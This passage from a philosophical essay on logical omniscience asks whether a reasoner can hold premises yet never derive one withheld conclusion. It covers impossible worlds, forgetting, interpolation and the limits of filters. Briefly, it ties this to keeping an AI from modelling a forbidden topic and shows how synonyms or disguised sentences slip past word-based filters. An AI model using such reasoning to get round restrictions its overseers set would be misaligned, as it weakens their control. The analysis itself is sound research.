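For any one question, the open cells together form a set of worlds, so the agent's beliefs relative to that question are closed under deduction. If something counts as believed when the agent believes it relative to at least one question, the result is the logic of local reasoning again, with a frame for each question. Questions add a description of the frames to that logic.

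Questions also separate a from a∨b, which topics could not do. "Did Ann or Ben send it?" has two cells, Yes and No. A recipient who rules out No believes a∨b (Ann or Ben sent it), but Ben is the only sender in some of the Yes worlds, so the recipient doesn't believe a (Ann sent it).

| Question | What the recipient leaves open |
|---|---|
| Did Ann or Ben send it? | Yes |
| Is it true that if Ann sent it, the last vase is gone? | Yes |
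| What is the truth about Ben, Hull and the vase? | Ben did not send it, nobody posted it in Hull, the last vase is gone |
| Did Ann send it? | Yes and No |

This satisfies all three demands. The third answer is the weak point because reaching it requires all four statements, and the recipient can't combine them under any question without learning a. The clause for belief doesn't determine how an answer to one question should affect the answer to another, so the modeller has to fill in the table.

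Much depends on whether considering "Did Ann or Ben send it?" involves considering "Did Ann send it?" If the subject of a disjunction is the merged subject of its parts, it does, and a follows as before. If the subject is only the yes-or-no question whether the disjunction is true, the recipient can answer without considering Ann separately. The second reading lets the recipient leave a underived, as it wants, but seems strained for someone who understands the question, since its words include "Ann".

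The recipient's limits also cannot explain the choice of questions. Dividing the worlds by the truth of b, h and s gives eight cells, and so does dividing them by a, b and h. An agent able to consider the first division could also consider the second, where statements 1, 2 and 3 rule out every cell except one, in which Ann is the sender.

Daniel Hoek developed the question-based approach into an account that Kipper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Idle Questions* as a web of questions and answers. Subject matter links the beliefs in this web, so it is less divided than isolated compartments would be. Kipper and colleagues object that the account faces omniscience problems very similar to those it was meant to solve. "Did Ann or Ben send it?" and "Did Ben send it?" are closely related questions, so any rule that made the recipient combine the answers to related questions would produce *a*.

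*Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* (Silva 2024) combines questions with impossible worlds. Relative to a question, the agent considers only worlds that answer it without contradiction, though those worlds may be incomplete or contradictory about other matters. The agent knows a statement outright if it knows that statement relative to some question. This explains how a mathematician can know that Goldbach's conjecture is true or false without knowing which. Knowledge is closed under known implication and under conjunction, but knowing φ doesn't guarantee knowing φ∨ψ.

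Closure under conjunction reveals the secret to the recipient. Every world that answers the combined question about Ann, Ben and Hull also answers the smaller questions behind statements 1, 2 and 3, so all three statements are true at every such world the recipient considers. These worlds also contain no contradictions about Ann, Ben and Hull, so Ann is the sender in all of them, and the recipient knows a.

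Silva would prefer to give up closure under conjunction, partly because of lotteries. If ticket 901 will win a lottery with 1,000 tickets, someone might know of each of the first 900 tickets that it will lose without knowing that all of them will, because the small doubts about each ticket add up. As a repair, Silva suggests that an agent may know nothing relative to a combined question because it hasn't integrated what it knows about the parts. The lottery gives the recipient little reason to leave a underived, since a depends on only three statements and the recipient combines other statements without hesitation.

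The repair can describe the recipient, but the modeller again has to leave out certain worlds. The recipient need not know a if they know nothing relative to any question that covers Ann, Ben and Hull together. Their knowledge of s then has to come from a question about Ben, Hull and the vase, and a world that answers this question may still be contradictory about Ann. In one such world, Ann both did and did not send the present, Ben did not send it, nobody posted it in Hull, and the shop still has its last vase. All four statements of the base are true there and s is false, so the recipient knows s only if the modeller leaves that world out.

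## Whether a competent reasoner can stop short of full closure

Whenever the recipient met all three demands, a modeller had used a list, a faulty world, a ban on certain steps or a table of answers to single out a. Because hard inferences are made of easy ones, it is hard to avoid this by modelling an ordinary reasoner, which makes easy inferences reliably and misses some hard ones. Such a model might seem less contrived because a might simply be among the inferences the reasoner misses.

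### Easy steps add up

Suppose an agent never fails to hold what follows from what it holds by a single application of a simple rule. This is one-step competence, and it sounds modest. But a short lemma shows how much it implies:

If a set of statements contains a proof's premises and everything the proof's rules yield in one step from its members, it also contains the proof's conclusion.

If a set is closed under each single rule, it contains every line of any proof from its members, however long. Each line is either a premise, which the set contains, or follows by one rule from earlier lines, so no line can be the first one missing. Some complete proof systems for propositional logic use only a few axiom patterns and the rule that takes φ and φ→ψ to ψ. An agent that holds every axiom and never misses a step of that rule is therefore logically omniscient.

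The recipient of the present can derive a in only two steps, first ¬b and then a. So an agent that holds statements 1 to 3 and has one-step competence everywhere also holds a.

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper call a consequence trivial if an agent's rules reach it within some fixed number of steps. Nobody can believe a set of premises, believe every trivial consequence of what they believe, and still not believe a conclusion that the rules eventually reach. Bjerring and Skipper call this the collapse result and point out that it doesn't depend on any formal theory of belief.

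The lemma is easy to overlook even when defining competence. Bjerring calls an agent moderately ideal if it knows everything it can infer from its knowledge by applying a rule once. By this definition, an agent that knows (A∧B)∧C also knows A∧B, which is one step away, and therefore A, which is one step from A∧B. Yet Bjerring says that such an agent will know C but may not know A. His example works only if the agent starts with a fixed stock of knowledge and adds one round of conclusions, in which case it can miss obvious consequences of those conclusions.

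### No subtly impossible worlds

Impossible worlds seemed to offer a middle position. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" and rejecting suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but didn't understand how to draw the distinction. If someone could draw it, a competent but limited agent would be one that rules out blatantly impossible worlds and leaves some subtly impossible ones open.

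In 2013 Bjerring proved that no space of worlds can satisfy three conditions together:

- It contains at least one impossible world. Here a world is a set of statements, and it is impossible if no assignment of truth values makes them all true.
- It contains no partial worlds. A world is partial if there is some statement such that it contains neither that statement nor its negation. Otherwise it is complete.
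- It contains no blatantly impossible worlds. A world is blatantly impossible if at most one application of a rule leads from its statements to some statement and its negation.

In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring gives a proof, resembling the lemma, that every complete but impossible world is blatantly impossible. The statements in such a world are inconsistent, so a complete set of rules can derive some C and also ¬C from them. If the world contains both, it is already blatantly impossible. If not, the world lacks at least one line of the derivation, and D is the first such line. The world contains every earlier line, so D follows in one step from statements it contains. Because the world is complete and lacks D, it contains ¬D. One step therefore yields D alongside ¬D, so the world is blatantly impossible.

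His original proof uses truth conditions instead. An impossible complete world must violate the rules for "not" or "if" somewhere. It contains a statement and its negation, or it contains φ, φ→ψ and ¬ψ, or it contains the negation of φ→ψ even though φ is false or ψ is true there. A reasoner can detect each of these faults in one step. So a complete world that contains a complicated contradiction also contains a simple one.

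The recipient's case is a small example of this. A complete world that contains the base and ¬a must also contain b or ¬b. If it contains b, statement 2 gives h, which contradicts statement 3. If it contains ¬b, statement 1 gives a, which contradicts ¬a. So no complete world can account for the recipient's ignorance of a with only a subtle inconsistency. The superposed world described earlier, which gave the fullest account of the recipient, is complete and contains both b and ¬b.

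Yudkowsky's mathematician faces a similar difficulty. A complete world in which 333 is prime contains either "3 times 111 is 333", which immediately implies that 333 is not prime, or its negation, which is a mistake in simple multiplication. Bjerring's theorem covers only propositional logic, but he expects similar results for stronger logics.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs impossible worlds because the agent is omniscient without them, for the reasons given at the start. Its definition of a blatant impossibility is more open to question. Bjerring chose some of the rules for convenience, such as one that takes A∧B to both A and B in a single application. He argues that under most standard sets of rules the same faults would take only a few steps to expose. The rules do have to be complete. An agent with incomplete rules may find no contradiction in some impossible worlds,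 but the lemma still applies to it, so one-step competence gives it every conclusion its own rules can reach. Konolige's agents are of this kind.

The definition also ignores length, so it counts A∧¬A as blatant even if A is a million symbols long. Bjerring replies that symbol count is a poor guide to difficulty, since "every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes" is short but neither obviously true nor obviously false. This is a good reason not to use length alone, but it doesn't make the million-symbol contradiction easy to spot. Someone who insisted on this point could keep some impossible worlds, but those worlds wouldn't help the recipient, because each statement in the base has at most three symbols.

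Bjerring can imagine giving up his requirement that worlds be complete more easily than his others, but he gives several reasons for caution. Partial worlds often represent subjects that an agent has never thought about, and a modeller can represent these by using a smaller language. Partial worlds also complicate the standard account of possibility as truth in at least one world, and anyone who uses them has to explain whether a statement that a world leaves open has a third truth value or none. Bjerring accepts that a reader who already likes partial worlds may take his theorem as a further argument for them.

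### Worlds that leave a question open

In the later paper, Bjerring considers partial worlds. One such world might contain "it is raining and it is cold" and leave everything else open. It contains no contradiction, and none follows from it, but it lacks "it is raining", which follows in one easy step.

If a competent agent rules out such worlds, the earlier proof applies again. When a world lacks some consequence of what it contains, the first missing line in the derivation of that consequence follows in one step from statements the world does contain. The agent therefore rules out every world with such a gap, along with every impossible world. Only worlds that contain all their own consequences remain, so the agent is omniscient again.

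If the agent instead leaves such worlds open, the framework doesn't guarantee even minimal competence. The agent can know that it is raining and cold without knowing that it is raining. It can also fail to know that if it is raining, it is raining.

Tolerating gaps does help the recipient, though. No contradiction can be derived from the impossible world that listed only the base, ¬b and s, which leaves open whether a is true. A recipient can therefore rule out every contradictory world, however deeply hidden the contradiction, and still not know a.

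A recipient who knows statement 1 and ¬b and rules out blatant contradictions can fail to know a, that Ann sent the present, only if some world they leave open contains neither a nor ¬a. Statement 1 and ¬b are true at every world they leave open, so any of these worlds that contained ¬a would be one step from a contradiction. Zoe, who doesn't know whether there is a dog in her yard, can describe a yard without one, but the recipient can't describe a situation in which Ann did not send the present without contradicting something they know in one step.

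### Oversights that nobody can locate

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that anyone who isn't omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what they know. He calls each such case an epistemic oversight. But he thinks that attributing any particular oversight to someone means calling them irrational.

He rejects two easy explanations of why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The first is distraction, since people often fail to consider an obvious consequence. But people believe many things they haven't considered, such as that the world won't end before next week. A reasonable test of belief is whether an attentive and sincere person would agree if asked, and such a person would agree to trivial consequences. The second explanation is that the mind is divided into frames. That fits some cases, but a mathematician may have all the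 premises of a proof written on one page and still not know most of what follows from them. If division were the whole explanation, she would know every consequence as soon as she joined the premises with "and".

Jago's own answer is to compare knowledge to vague words such as "greedy". At a party, a guest who takes three sweets isn't greedy and a guest who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. Similarly, in a long deduction from things a person knows to something they don't know, there must be some step at which they stop knowing what follows, but nobody can ever say which. Oversights exist, but it is never determinate that a particular one has occurred.

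To make this precise, he ranks worlds by the size of the smallest proof that they are inconsistent. Each step in his proof system breaks a statement into its parts, and the size of a proof is the number of nodes in the resulting tree. A world with an obvious contradiction has a low rank. Consistent worlds have the highest rank, even if they are partial. A rational agent leaves open only worlds above some vague threshold. For a given threshold, a conclusion is a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the threshold contains the premises and makes the conclusion false. Such a world may leave the conclusion undecided, so C may follow trivially from A together with B, and B from A, without C following trivially from A.

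Jago then gives each agent its actual set of open worlds and one variant of that set for each statement φ. If no open world makes φ false, the variant drops the impossible worlds where φ isn't true. A claim about the agent's knowledge is determinate if it is true on every variant. He proves that an agent never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of what it determinately knows.

Let the recipient's set of worlds contain the actual world and a world that lists only the base, ¬b and s. Variants only remove worlds, so the recipient determinately knows the base. The recipient doesn't know a on the actual set, but does on the variant for a, which keeps only the actual world. It is therefore indeterminate whether the recipient knows who sent the present, whereas the specification requires a definite no. Adding an open world where a is false would make the answer definite. But since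 the recipient knows ¬b, that world would contain a∨b and ¬b, so the proof that it is inconsistent would have at most four nodes. Jago's measure starts to count the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B as trivial at exactly that size.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. By the same measure, deriving ¬b from the base takes five nodes, deriving a takes six, and deriving s takes eight. One of the inferences Jago lists as ordinarily trivial, from "not both A and B" to "not A or not B", takes seven. So if s is a trivial consequence of the base under a given threshold, then a is too.

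Jago's reply concedes that agents miss obvious consequences, on condition that nobody can say which ones. The specification names the missing consequence in advance.

### Competence as the ability to take the next step

Bjerring and Skipper agree that oversights must exist, but they think that attributing a specific oversight to an agent need not make the agent incompetent. If you believe that it is raining and that the streets are wet whenever it rains, you can say at once that the streets are wet, though you may not have believed this until someone's question prompted you to infer it. On this view, competence is the ability to reach new beliefs, and it doesn't require already having them.

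Their logic has the usual belief operator and a new operator meaning "after some n steps of reasoning". An agent believes q after some n steps when, for each world it leaves open, it can use its rules to derive q in at most n steps from the statements true there. For this definition, they count any incomplete or inconsistent set of statements as an impossible world. They prove that if q follows from some beliefs within n steps, the agent can come to believe q after n steps. The steps add up, so an agent that can believe p after one step and p→q after two can believe q after four, because the final inference takes one more.

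Bjerring and Skipper also offer a counterexample to Jago. A simple program believes p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on, and can apply only one rule, once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. Since the program isn't omniscient, it must miss some trivial consequence, so it definitely doesn't believe p₂. Jago could answer that the program would agree to p₂ if asked, which by his test means that it already believes p₂. The two sides are therefore using "believe" somewhat differently. Bjerring and Skipper count only what the agent has reached so far. Their usage has an advantage when an agent is asked about each of its trivial consequences in turn and always says "yes". Under Jago's test, each answer is evidence that the agent already believed that consequence, yet the lemma implies that it missed at least one. On Bjerring and Skipper's usage, the answers don't conflict with the lemma if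 each question prompts a new inference.

The drawback is that, at any given moment, even a competent agent fails to believe some obvious consequences of its beliefs. The recipient can therefore fail to believe a, but only temporarily, as with Jago's time-indexed agents. A recipient who believes the base and has the usual rules can come to believe a in two steps, or in one step if they already believe ¬b. If someone asks whether Ann sent the present, a competent recipient works it out and says yes.

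Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, also combines impossible worlds with an operator for mental acts, but doesn't count steps. The act, realising that a statement is true, removes every impossible world where the statement isn't true and leaves all the possible worlds in place. Mai proves that if an agent knows φ and φ entails ψ, then the agent knows ψ after realising ψ, provided that ψ is not itself about knowledge or realisation. Mai concludes that such agents are neither omniscient nor incompetent, because they are in a position to know every consequence of what they know but don't already know them all.

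This operator separates the recipient from the neighbour, who never learned that Ann or Ben sent the present. When the recipient realises a, the partial world disappears, leaving only the actual world, so the recipient knows a. For the neighbour, the world where Ann didn't send the present is possible, and realising a doesn't remove it, so the neighbour still doesn't know a. "After realising a, the agent knows a" is therefore true of the recipient and false of the neighbour, so the logic can distinguish a conclusion an agent hasn't derived from one it can't derive.

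Mai's logic describes competence less well. Bjerring and Skipper's agents reach only nearby consequences in a few steps, but Mai's agents can reach a theorem a thousand lines away in a single act. Mai considers it an advantage that the semantics has no inference rules, since this makes the models much simpler. But without them the logic can't distinguish an obvious consequence from a remote one. An agent that never realised anything would still count as competent. So would a recipient who realised every true statement about Ben, Hull and the vase but never realised a, since the logic doesn't determine which of these acts an agent performs.

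### The step the recipient must not take

By the lemma, every proof of a from the base must contain a step that the recipient doesn't take. In the shortest proof, this is the step from a∨b and ¬b to a, because the recipient is supposed to hold both premises. The ban described earlier, on resolution steps whose result mentions a, also blocks every other route, including the one through a∨h, and leaves the recipient in a stable position. The lemma rules out only an agent that takes every easy step and still stops short of full closure.

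A limit on reasoning that applies equally to every subject, like the missing rules, step counts and belief levels considered earlier, either blocks conclusions the recipient wants or only delays *a*. To leave only *a* underived, something has to treat it differently because of its subject.

An agent with such an exception may not be competent. It lacks one-step competence, which allows no exceptions. In a 2009 passage that Bjerring quotes, Jago writes that an agent can be rational if it is able to reason by the rules and does so as far as its resources allow. The recipient has the ability and the resources but doesn't use them in this case, so by that standard it falls short of rationality.

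A more lenient standard requires only a general capacity to make such inferences. Bjerring describes someone who knows that it has started to rain and that they will get wet if it rains, but who is distracted by a passing car and never concludes that they will get wet. They still have the capacity even though they fail to use it once. The recipient's capacity is also general, since they apply the same rule correctly to every other subject. But unlike the distracted person, the recipient would not draw the conclusion even when asked about it, so their lapse is hard to attribute to distraction.

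Bjerring and Skipper's definition of competence is too weak to show that the recipient reasons well. It counts a consequence as trivial only relative to the agent's rules, and it leaves open which rules those are. A modeller could therefore delete every instance of a rule that leads to a statement about Ann. Then a would no longer be a trivial consequence of the base, and the recipient would count as competent without deriving it. An agent with no rules at all would also count as competent.

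Jago's stricter reason to expect closure is that the meanings of words like "and" and "or" are tied to the simple inferences they allow. Someone who regularly refused to infer B from "A or B" and "not A" would probably not understand "or". This is less plausible for someone who makes the inference every time except when it would reveal who sent a present. They could explain why the inference is valid and notice when somebody else failed to make it. It seems more accurate to say that they understand "or" but make an exception in using it, so that they are competent about Ben, Hull and the vase but not about Ann.

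## Whether the gap stays on the chosen conclusion

An exception for Ann can be too narrow, so that the recipient can still learn from a differently worded conclusion who sent the present, or too wide, so that the recipient also loses conclusions that would not have revealed the sender. For a single atomic statement, logicians have an operation that avoids both faults, but its guarantee covers only the vocabulary and information that the recipient has at the time.

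### Removing one word

Logicians call the operation forgetting. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter defined it in 1994 for first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", with a view to agents that act in a changing world and want to drop information about the past without losing any about the present or future. Many other definitions followed, and *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) proposes a single definition for any logic. In that definition, forgetting a term means keeping exactly those consequences of the base that can be written without the term.

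George Boole gave a way to compute this for propositional logic in 1854. His method is to write the base once with a replaced by "true" and once with a replaced by "false", and join the two versions with "or". If a is true, the recipient's base comes to ¬b, ¬h and s. If a is false, statement 1 implies that Ben is the sender, statement 2 then implies that he posted the present in Hull, and statement 3 contradicts that. An impossible alternative adds nothing to an "or", so the result is ¬b∧¬h∧s. But anyone who does this calculation learns along the way that Ann must have sent the present.

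Delgrande describes a second method, in which a never appears as a conclusion. It first resolves every clause that contains a with every clause that contains ¬a, which the earlier ban on deriving a also allowed. For the recipient, this gives {b,s}. The method then discards every clause that contains a or ¬a, which the ban did not do.

The new base is {b,s}, {¬b,h} and {¬h}, which still yields ¬b and s. It cannot yield a, because all three clauses can be true whether or not Ann sent the present. The recipient now knows exactly what the neighbour knows. Under the ban, statements 1 and 4 stayed in the base, so a could be derived but was not.

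The new base is a uniform interpolant. William Craig proved in 1957 that if φ entails ψ, some statement in their shared vocabulary, called an interpolant, follows from φ and entails ψ. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives the example of "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", which entails "something big is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "some cat is big", which mentions neither green things nor dogs.

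A uniform interpolant does the same job for many conclusions at once. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, call χ a uniform interpolant of φ for a permitted vocabulary σ when three conditions hold:

- φ entails χ.
- χ uses only terms from σ.
- χ entails every ψ that φ entails, as long as φ and ψ share no terms outside σ.

If σ contains b, h and s, the second condition keeps a out and the third keeps every consequence about Ben, Hull and the vase. In propositional logic a uniform interpolant always exists, and any two are logically equivalent. Delgrande also proves that the result doesn't depend on how the base is written. With belief levels, by contrast, adding a statement that already followed changed the recipient's beliefs.

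The loss can be counted by treating logically equivalent statements as the same. Each statement is then determined by the set of worlds where it is true, so the sixteen worlds give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different statements. The original base is true at only one world, so it entails the 32,768 statements that are true there. Only 128 of these can be written without a, because b, h and s alone give 256 different statements, half of which are true at that world.

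The recipient keeps only 128 of 32,768 statements but loses less than that ratio suggests. The 128 statements answer every question that the recipient can ask about Ben, Hull and the vase. A recipient who kept the word a would also hold many statements that mention Ann harmlessly, such as a→s, which follows from s.

Forgetting also partly answers Kubono and Tojo's objection to awareness logic, since the recipient can now infer s from statements that don't mention Ann. But b∨s has lost its support, so a recipient who wondered why it was true would find no reason.

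How much survives depends on the agent's logic. Delgrande shows that in first-degree entailment, a relevance logic, forgetting an atom just means deleting the clauses that mention it. An agent with this logic would be left with {¬b,h} and {¬h} but not b∨s, because it could never have combined statements 1 and 4.

### Other words for the same fact

Suppose the recipient also learns that the sender lives at number 5 (m) if and only if Ann is the sender. This adds the clauses {a,¬m} and {¬a,m}. To forget a, we now resolve each of {a,b} and {a,¬m} with each of {¬a,s} and {¬a,m}. This gives {b,s}, {b,m} and {¬m,s}, plus a trivial clause. Since ¬b still follows, {b,m} gives m, and the recipient concludes that the sender lives at number 5.

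The new base contains all four original statements with m written in place of a, plus b∨s, which follows from them. So forgetting has only renamed the secret. The link between m and a is gone because it mentions a, so a recipient who knows nothing else about the street would not yet have a name. But a recipient who remembers Ann's address, or goes to number 5, can recover the secret.

Forgetting m as well solves the problem here and leaves the same 128 statements as before. But a theorem by the logician Evert Beth implies that the problem can arise even when no other single word means the same as *a*. Let T be some background information. T defines *a* *implicitly* in terms of certain other words if any two situations that fit T and agree on those words also agree on *a*. T defines *a* *explicitly* if it entails a↔ψ for some ψ that uses only those words. Every explicit definition is also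 an implicit one. Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, and it holds for propositional logic too.

Now suppose that the base entails a, and that some part T of the base determines whether a is true given the truth about everything else. By Beth's theorem, T entails a↔ψ for some ψ that doesn't mention a. The base therefore entails ψ, and still does after a is forgotten, because ψ doesn't mention a. So if the background defines a, the information in a remains after the word is forgotten.

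According to *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026), Beth reached his theorem by thinking about a method that Alessandro Padoa had used in the foundations of geometry. The method shows that a term can't be defined from others by finding two situations that fit the theory and differ only in that term. Statements 2, 3 and 4 pass this test for the recipient, because they are all true if the vase has gone, Ben did not send the present and nobody posted it in Hull, whether or not Ann sent it. So they supply no synonym for a.

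The choice of T matters a great deal. The base entails both a and s, so they are equivalent given the whole base, and a is equivalent to each of the other 127 statements for the same reason. An automatic check that blocked everything equivalent to a, given all that the recipient believes, would therefore block the whole region. The check has to treat m↔a as a standing link between two descriptions and statements 1 to 4 as evidence. Their logical form doesn't mark that difference, so a modeller has to decide which statements count as links and which as evidence.

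The gap can spread to conclusions that the recipient wanted. People usually assume that a present has one sender. If the recipient assumes that either Ann or Ben sent this one, but not both, then "Ann sent it" (a) is equivalent to "Ben did not send it" (¬b). The recipient wanted to conclude ¬b, but withholding a means forgetting b as well, which leaves only {h,s} and {¬h}. The recipient still has s, but can now hold only eight different statements instead of 128.

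A synonym can also be a combination of harmless facts. Suppose Ann is the only person in the village who both lives in Mill Lane and keeps bees. After forgetting a, the recipient still concludes that the sender lives in Mill Lane and keeps bees. Either fact alone is safe, so forgetting one of them is enough to protect the secret. But the logic gives no reason to forget one rather than the other, and either way the recipient loses a harmless fact.

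Yudkowsky's mathematician, who must not know whether 333 is prime, is in a similar position. "Prime" has an explicit definition in terms of multiplication, as a whole number greater than 1 that isn't the product of two smaller whole numbers. If she forgets the word "prime", she loses nothing else and still knows that 333 is 3 times 111. If she forgets multiplication too, she loses most of arithmetic.

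### Lists of words to lose and words to keep

*Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) points out that forgetting and uniform interpolation both shrink a language while preserving what the rest of it can express. Usually, forgetting specifies the words to remove, while uniform interpolation specifies the words to keep. In propositional logic with a fixed vocabulary, the two are equivalent because either list determines the other.

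The two instructions give different results when the vocabulary grows. An instruction to remove a lets m through when the recipient hears about number 5. An instruction to keep only b, h and s blocks m, but it also blocks every other new subject, including whether the present came by post. A list of forbidden words has the weakness that Yudkowsky suspected in naive designs for an AI that must not model a basement, and a list of permitted words avoids it only by stopping the agent from learning about anything new.

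### When the secret is not a single word

The exact result for a depends on a being an atom. In first-order logic, a sentence such as "John is a student" is built from a name and a predicate, and Delgrande shows that we can't forget it just by keeping every consequence that doesn't contain it. We would still keep "There is someone who is John and who is a student", which entails the forbidden sentence. He concludes that forgetting should apply to terms of the language, never to whole assertions.

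Removing a term can take away far too much information. Delgrande imagines a knowledge base containing the claim that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. If a changing climate made this false, an agent that responded by forgetting hummingbirds would also forget their size and colouring.

Forgetting a name removes less information, because it replaces the name with "someone". Forgetting John in "John and Sue are students, and John is not Sue" leaves "there is a student other than Sue". If we described the present from Ann this way, forgetting her name would leave the recipient knowing that somebody sent it, but would also remove her name from every other fact about her.

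Lin and Reiter defined a separate operation for facts. Its result is true in every situation that differs from one the base allows at most in whether the chosen fact holds. Applied to "everyone is a student" and the fact that John is a student, it gives the precise result "everyone other than John is a student". Delgrande classes this as belief contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief but keeps its language. The operation still doesn't deal with synonyms, because only the chosen fact may vary. If the recipient has inferred that the sender lives at number 5, that conclusion stays.

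### The cost of computing and checking

Forgetting one atom takes little computation. If i clauses contain a and j contain ¬a, resolution replaces them with at most i×j new clauses. For the recipient, i and j are both 1, so the base shrinks from four clauses to three. If i and j are both 10, up to 100 new clauses replace the original 20.

Repeating this for many atoms can make the base grow exponentially. Boole's method at most doubles the base for each atom, so ten atoms can multiply its length by about a thousand. *The ghosts of forgotten things* (2020) notes that forgetting causes no growth for some formulas, and that exponential space is always enough in propositional logic.

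*Propositional Independence* (2011) gives a short argument that no method avoids the difficulty in general. Forgetting everything in a formula leaves a statement that is always true if the formula was consistent and always false if it wasn't. A fast method of forgetting would therefore give a fast test for consistency, which can exist only if P = NP. The paper also considers a finer operation that can forget a statement and its negation separately. It shows that the result of this operation may be far longer than the original formula, even if we ignore the time needed to compute it, unless an assumption that complexity theorists consider unlikely is true.

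The result of forgetting a relation may not be expressible in first-order logic, as Lin and Reiter had already noticed. Each entailment has an interpolant, but sometimes no single sentence works for all the conclusions. One can always write the result by replacing the relation with "some relation", but quantifying over relations requires a stronger language. Some logics of knowledge have the same problem. Delgrande lists S4, in which an agent knows what it knows but may not know what it doesn't know, among the logics without uniform interpolants.

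A designer can avoid these drawbacks by leaving the base unchanged and refusing every question that mentions the atom a. Delgrande points out that deciding whether a permitted statement survives forgetting is no harder than deciding whether the original base entails it. Refusing questions this way is atom-generated awareness again, with the original premises still in the base.

It is easy to check whether a sentence contains a. A filter that blocks every sentence containing a also blocks some harmless ones, such as (a∨¬a)∧s, but nothing is lost because the equivalent sentence s gets through. It is much harder to check whether a sentence that doesn't contain a is equivalent to a. Let χ be any formula that contains neither a nor m. Given m↔a, the sentence m∧χ is equivalent to a exactly when χ is a logical truth, so recognising every sentence equivalent to a is at least as hard as recognising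 every logical truth. In propositional logic both problems are coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method is fast in all cases.

In first-order logic the problem is undecidable, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. An exhaustive search for proofs will eventually expose any disguised version of the withheld conclusion, but if it hasn't found a proof yet, the sentence may be harmless or the search may need more time. If a filter releases sentences before the search has finished, it will sometimes let a disguised version through. Waiting for the search to finish would hold back some harmless sentences forever.

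Requiring the filter to catch only the disguises that the recipient could see through would make its task manageable if the recipient had modest abilities. But this recipient is supposed to reason without limit about Ben, Hull and the vase, and would use the same abilities on any disguise written in permitted words.

### New information

The recipient can still learn the secret after forgetting a. The recipient is then in the neighbour's position, and a friend's remark that Ann or Ben sent the present is enough to give the secret away. Delgrande uses the standard term *expansion* for this kind of learning, in which an agent adds a statement to its beliefs and accepts everything that now follows.

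Together with news that doesn't mention Ann, the shortened base entails every conclusion not mentioning her that the original would have entailed. Suppose the original base and some news θ together entail ψ, and neither θ nor ψ mentions a. Then the original base alone entails θ→ψ, which doesn't mention a either. By the third condition on uniform interpolants, the shortened base also entails θ→ψ, so a recipient who learns θ can infer ψ.

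News that does mention Ann is different, even if the recipient forgets a again right after hearing it. Suppose the news is that anything from Ann or Ben comes by post. With the original base, the recipient could have concluded that the present came by post, which reveals nothing about who sent it. The shortened base lacks statement 1, so this conclusion no longer follows, and forgetting a again can't restore it.

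The order of events also matters for synonyms. If the recipient learns that only Ann lives at number 5 and then forgets a, the recipient still has the sender's address. If the recipient forgets a first, the same news no longer gives the address, because the recipient has no information that Ann was the sender. Forgetting early therefore protects the recipient from synonyms learned later, but it removes premises that would have supported new, harmless conclusions.

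## Whether the premises must be given up as well

A recipient who forgets a gives up statement 1 of the base, "Ann or Ben sent it". A recipient who only refuses to derive a keeps statements 1, 2 and 3, which together entail a. Whether this second recipient lacks a depends on what counts as having a piece of information.

### Information that nobody has looked up

Robert Stalnaker makes the strongest case that people already hold the conclusions they leave underived. He treats what people believe as the set of possible worlds that their beliefs leave open, and he ascribes beliefs to explain what people do. On this account, a person's information is not a list of statements from which one could be missing. Statements 1, 2 and 3 together rule out every world in which Ann did not send the present, so a recipient with that information also has the information that Ann sent it, whatever they would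 say if asked.

In two papers on logical omniscience, from 1991 and 1999, Stalnaker explains failures of deduction as failures of access. A person can have information without being able to get at it, and deduction is one way of getting at it. Most people can recite the alphabet, so they already have the information about which letter comes before Q, but they have to stop and think to say it. On Stalnaker's view, a person who knows the premises of a proof but not the theorem is in the same position, but needs a much longer search.

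This is also a problem for the idea that explicit beliefs are those a person has stored as sentences. A person may be unable to retrieve a stored sentence, yet can immediately access a belief they never stored, such as that no elephant has visited the Moon.

The other side of the dispute counts only explicit belief as belief. Klassen, following Levesque, describes explicit beliefs as an agent's "real" beliefs. He cites a proposal by Robert Kowalski for agents that take in information, reason for a limited time, act, and then start again. A conclusion that such an agent has not reached when its time runs out has no effect on what it does. The logic in van Benthem's *Merging Observation and Access in Dynamic Logic* (2008) has two kinds of act, "bare seeing" and "conscious realization", so an agent can have seen everything that settles a question without realising the answer.

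Both sides accept that having information differs from reaching it, so for someone who simply hasn't finished thinking, the dispute is mostly about the word "belief". The recipient is a harder case because the failure is permanent. If no question or prompt could ever lead the recipient to a, it is difficult to say in what sense the recipient has it. A defender of Stalnaker can reply that the recipient derived s, which follows only from all four statements together, and that those statements leave open a single world, in which Ann sent the present. But the last step to s uses only b∨s and ¬b, which leave a open, so the reply works only for someone who already thinks of the recipient's beliefs as one set of worlds.

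The ban on deriving *a* applies to sentences that contain a certain word, so it needs a different picture. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that standard Bayesian models, which represent belief by probabilities, treat all information as instantly accessible. He would like a model that drops this assumption without supposing that people store information as sentences, but he says it isn't obvious whether anyone can build one. In such a model, it would be unclear what the ban applies to.

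If Stalnaker is right, the specification can't be met. A conclusion can be absent only if it is underivable, so a recipient who wants to lack *a* must also lack some of the information that entails it. Yudkowsky's mathematician can't lack the information that 333 is not prime, even by giving up premises, because there is no possible world in which 333 is prime and so "333 is not prime" rules nothing out. Stalnaker treats such ignorance as ignorance about words, in her case about whether the sentence "333 is prime" expresses a truth.

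### Giving up a belief

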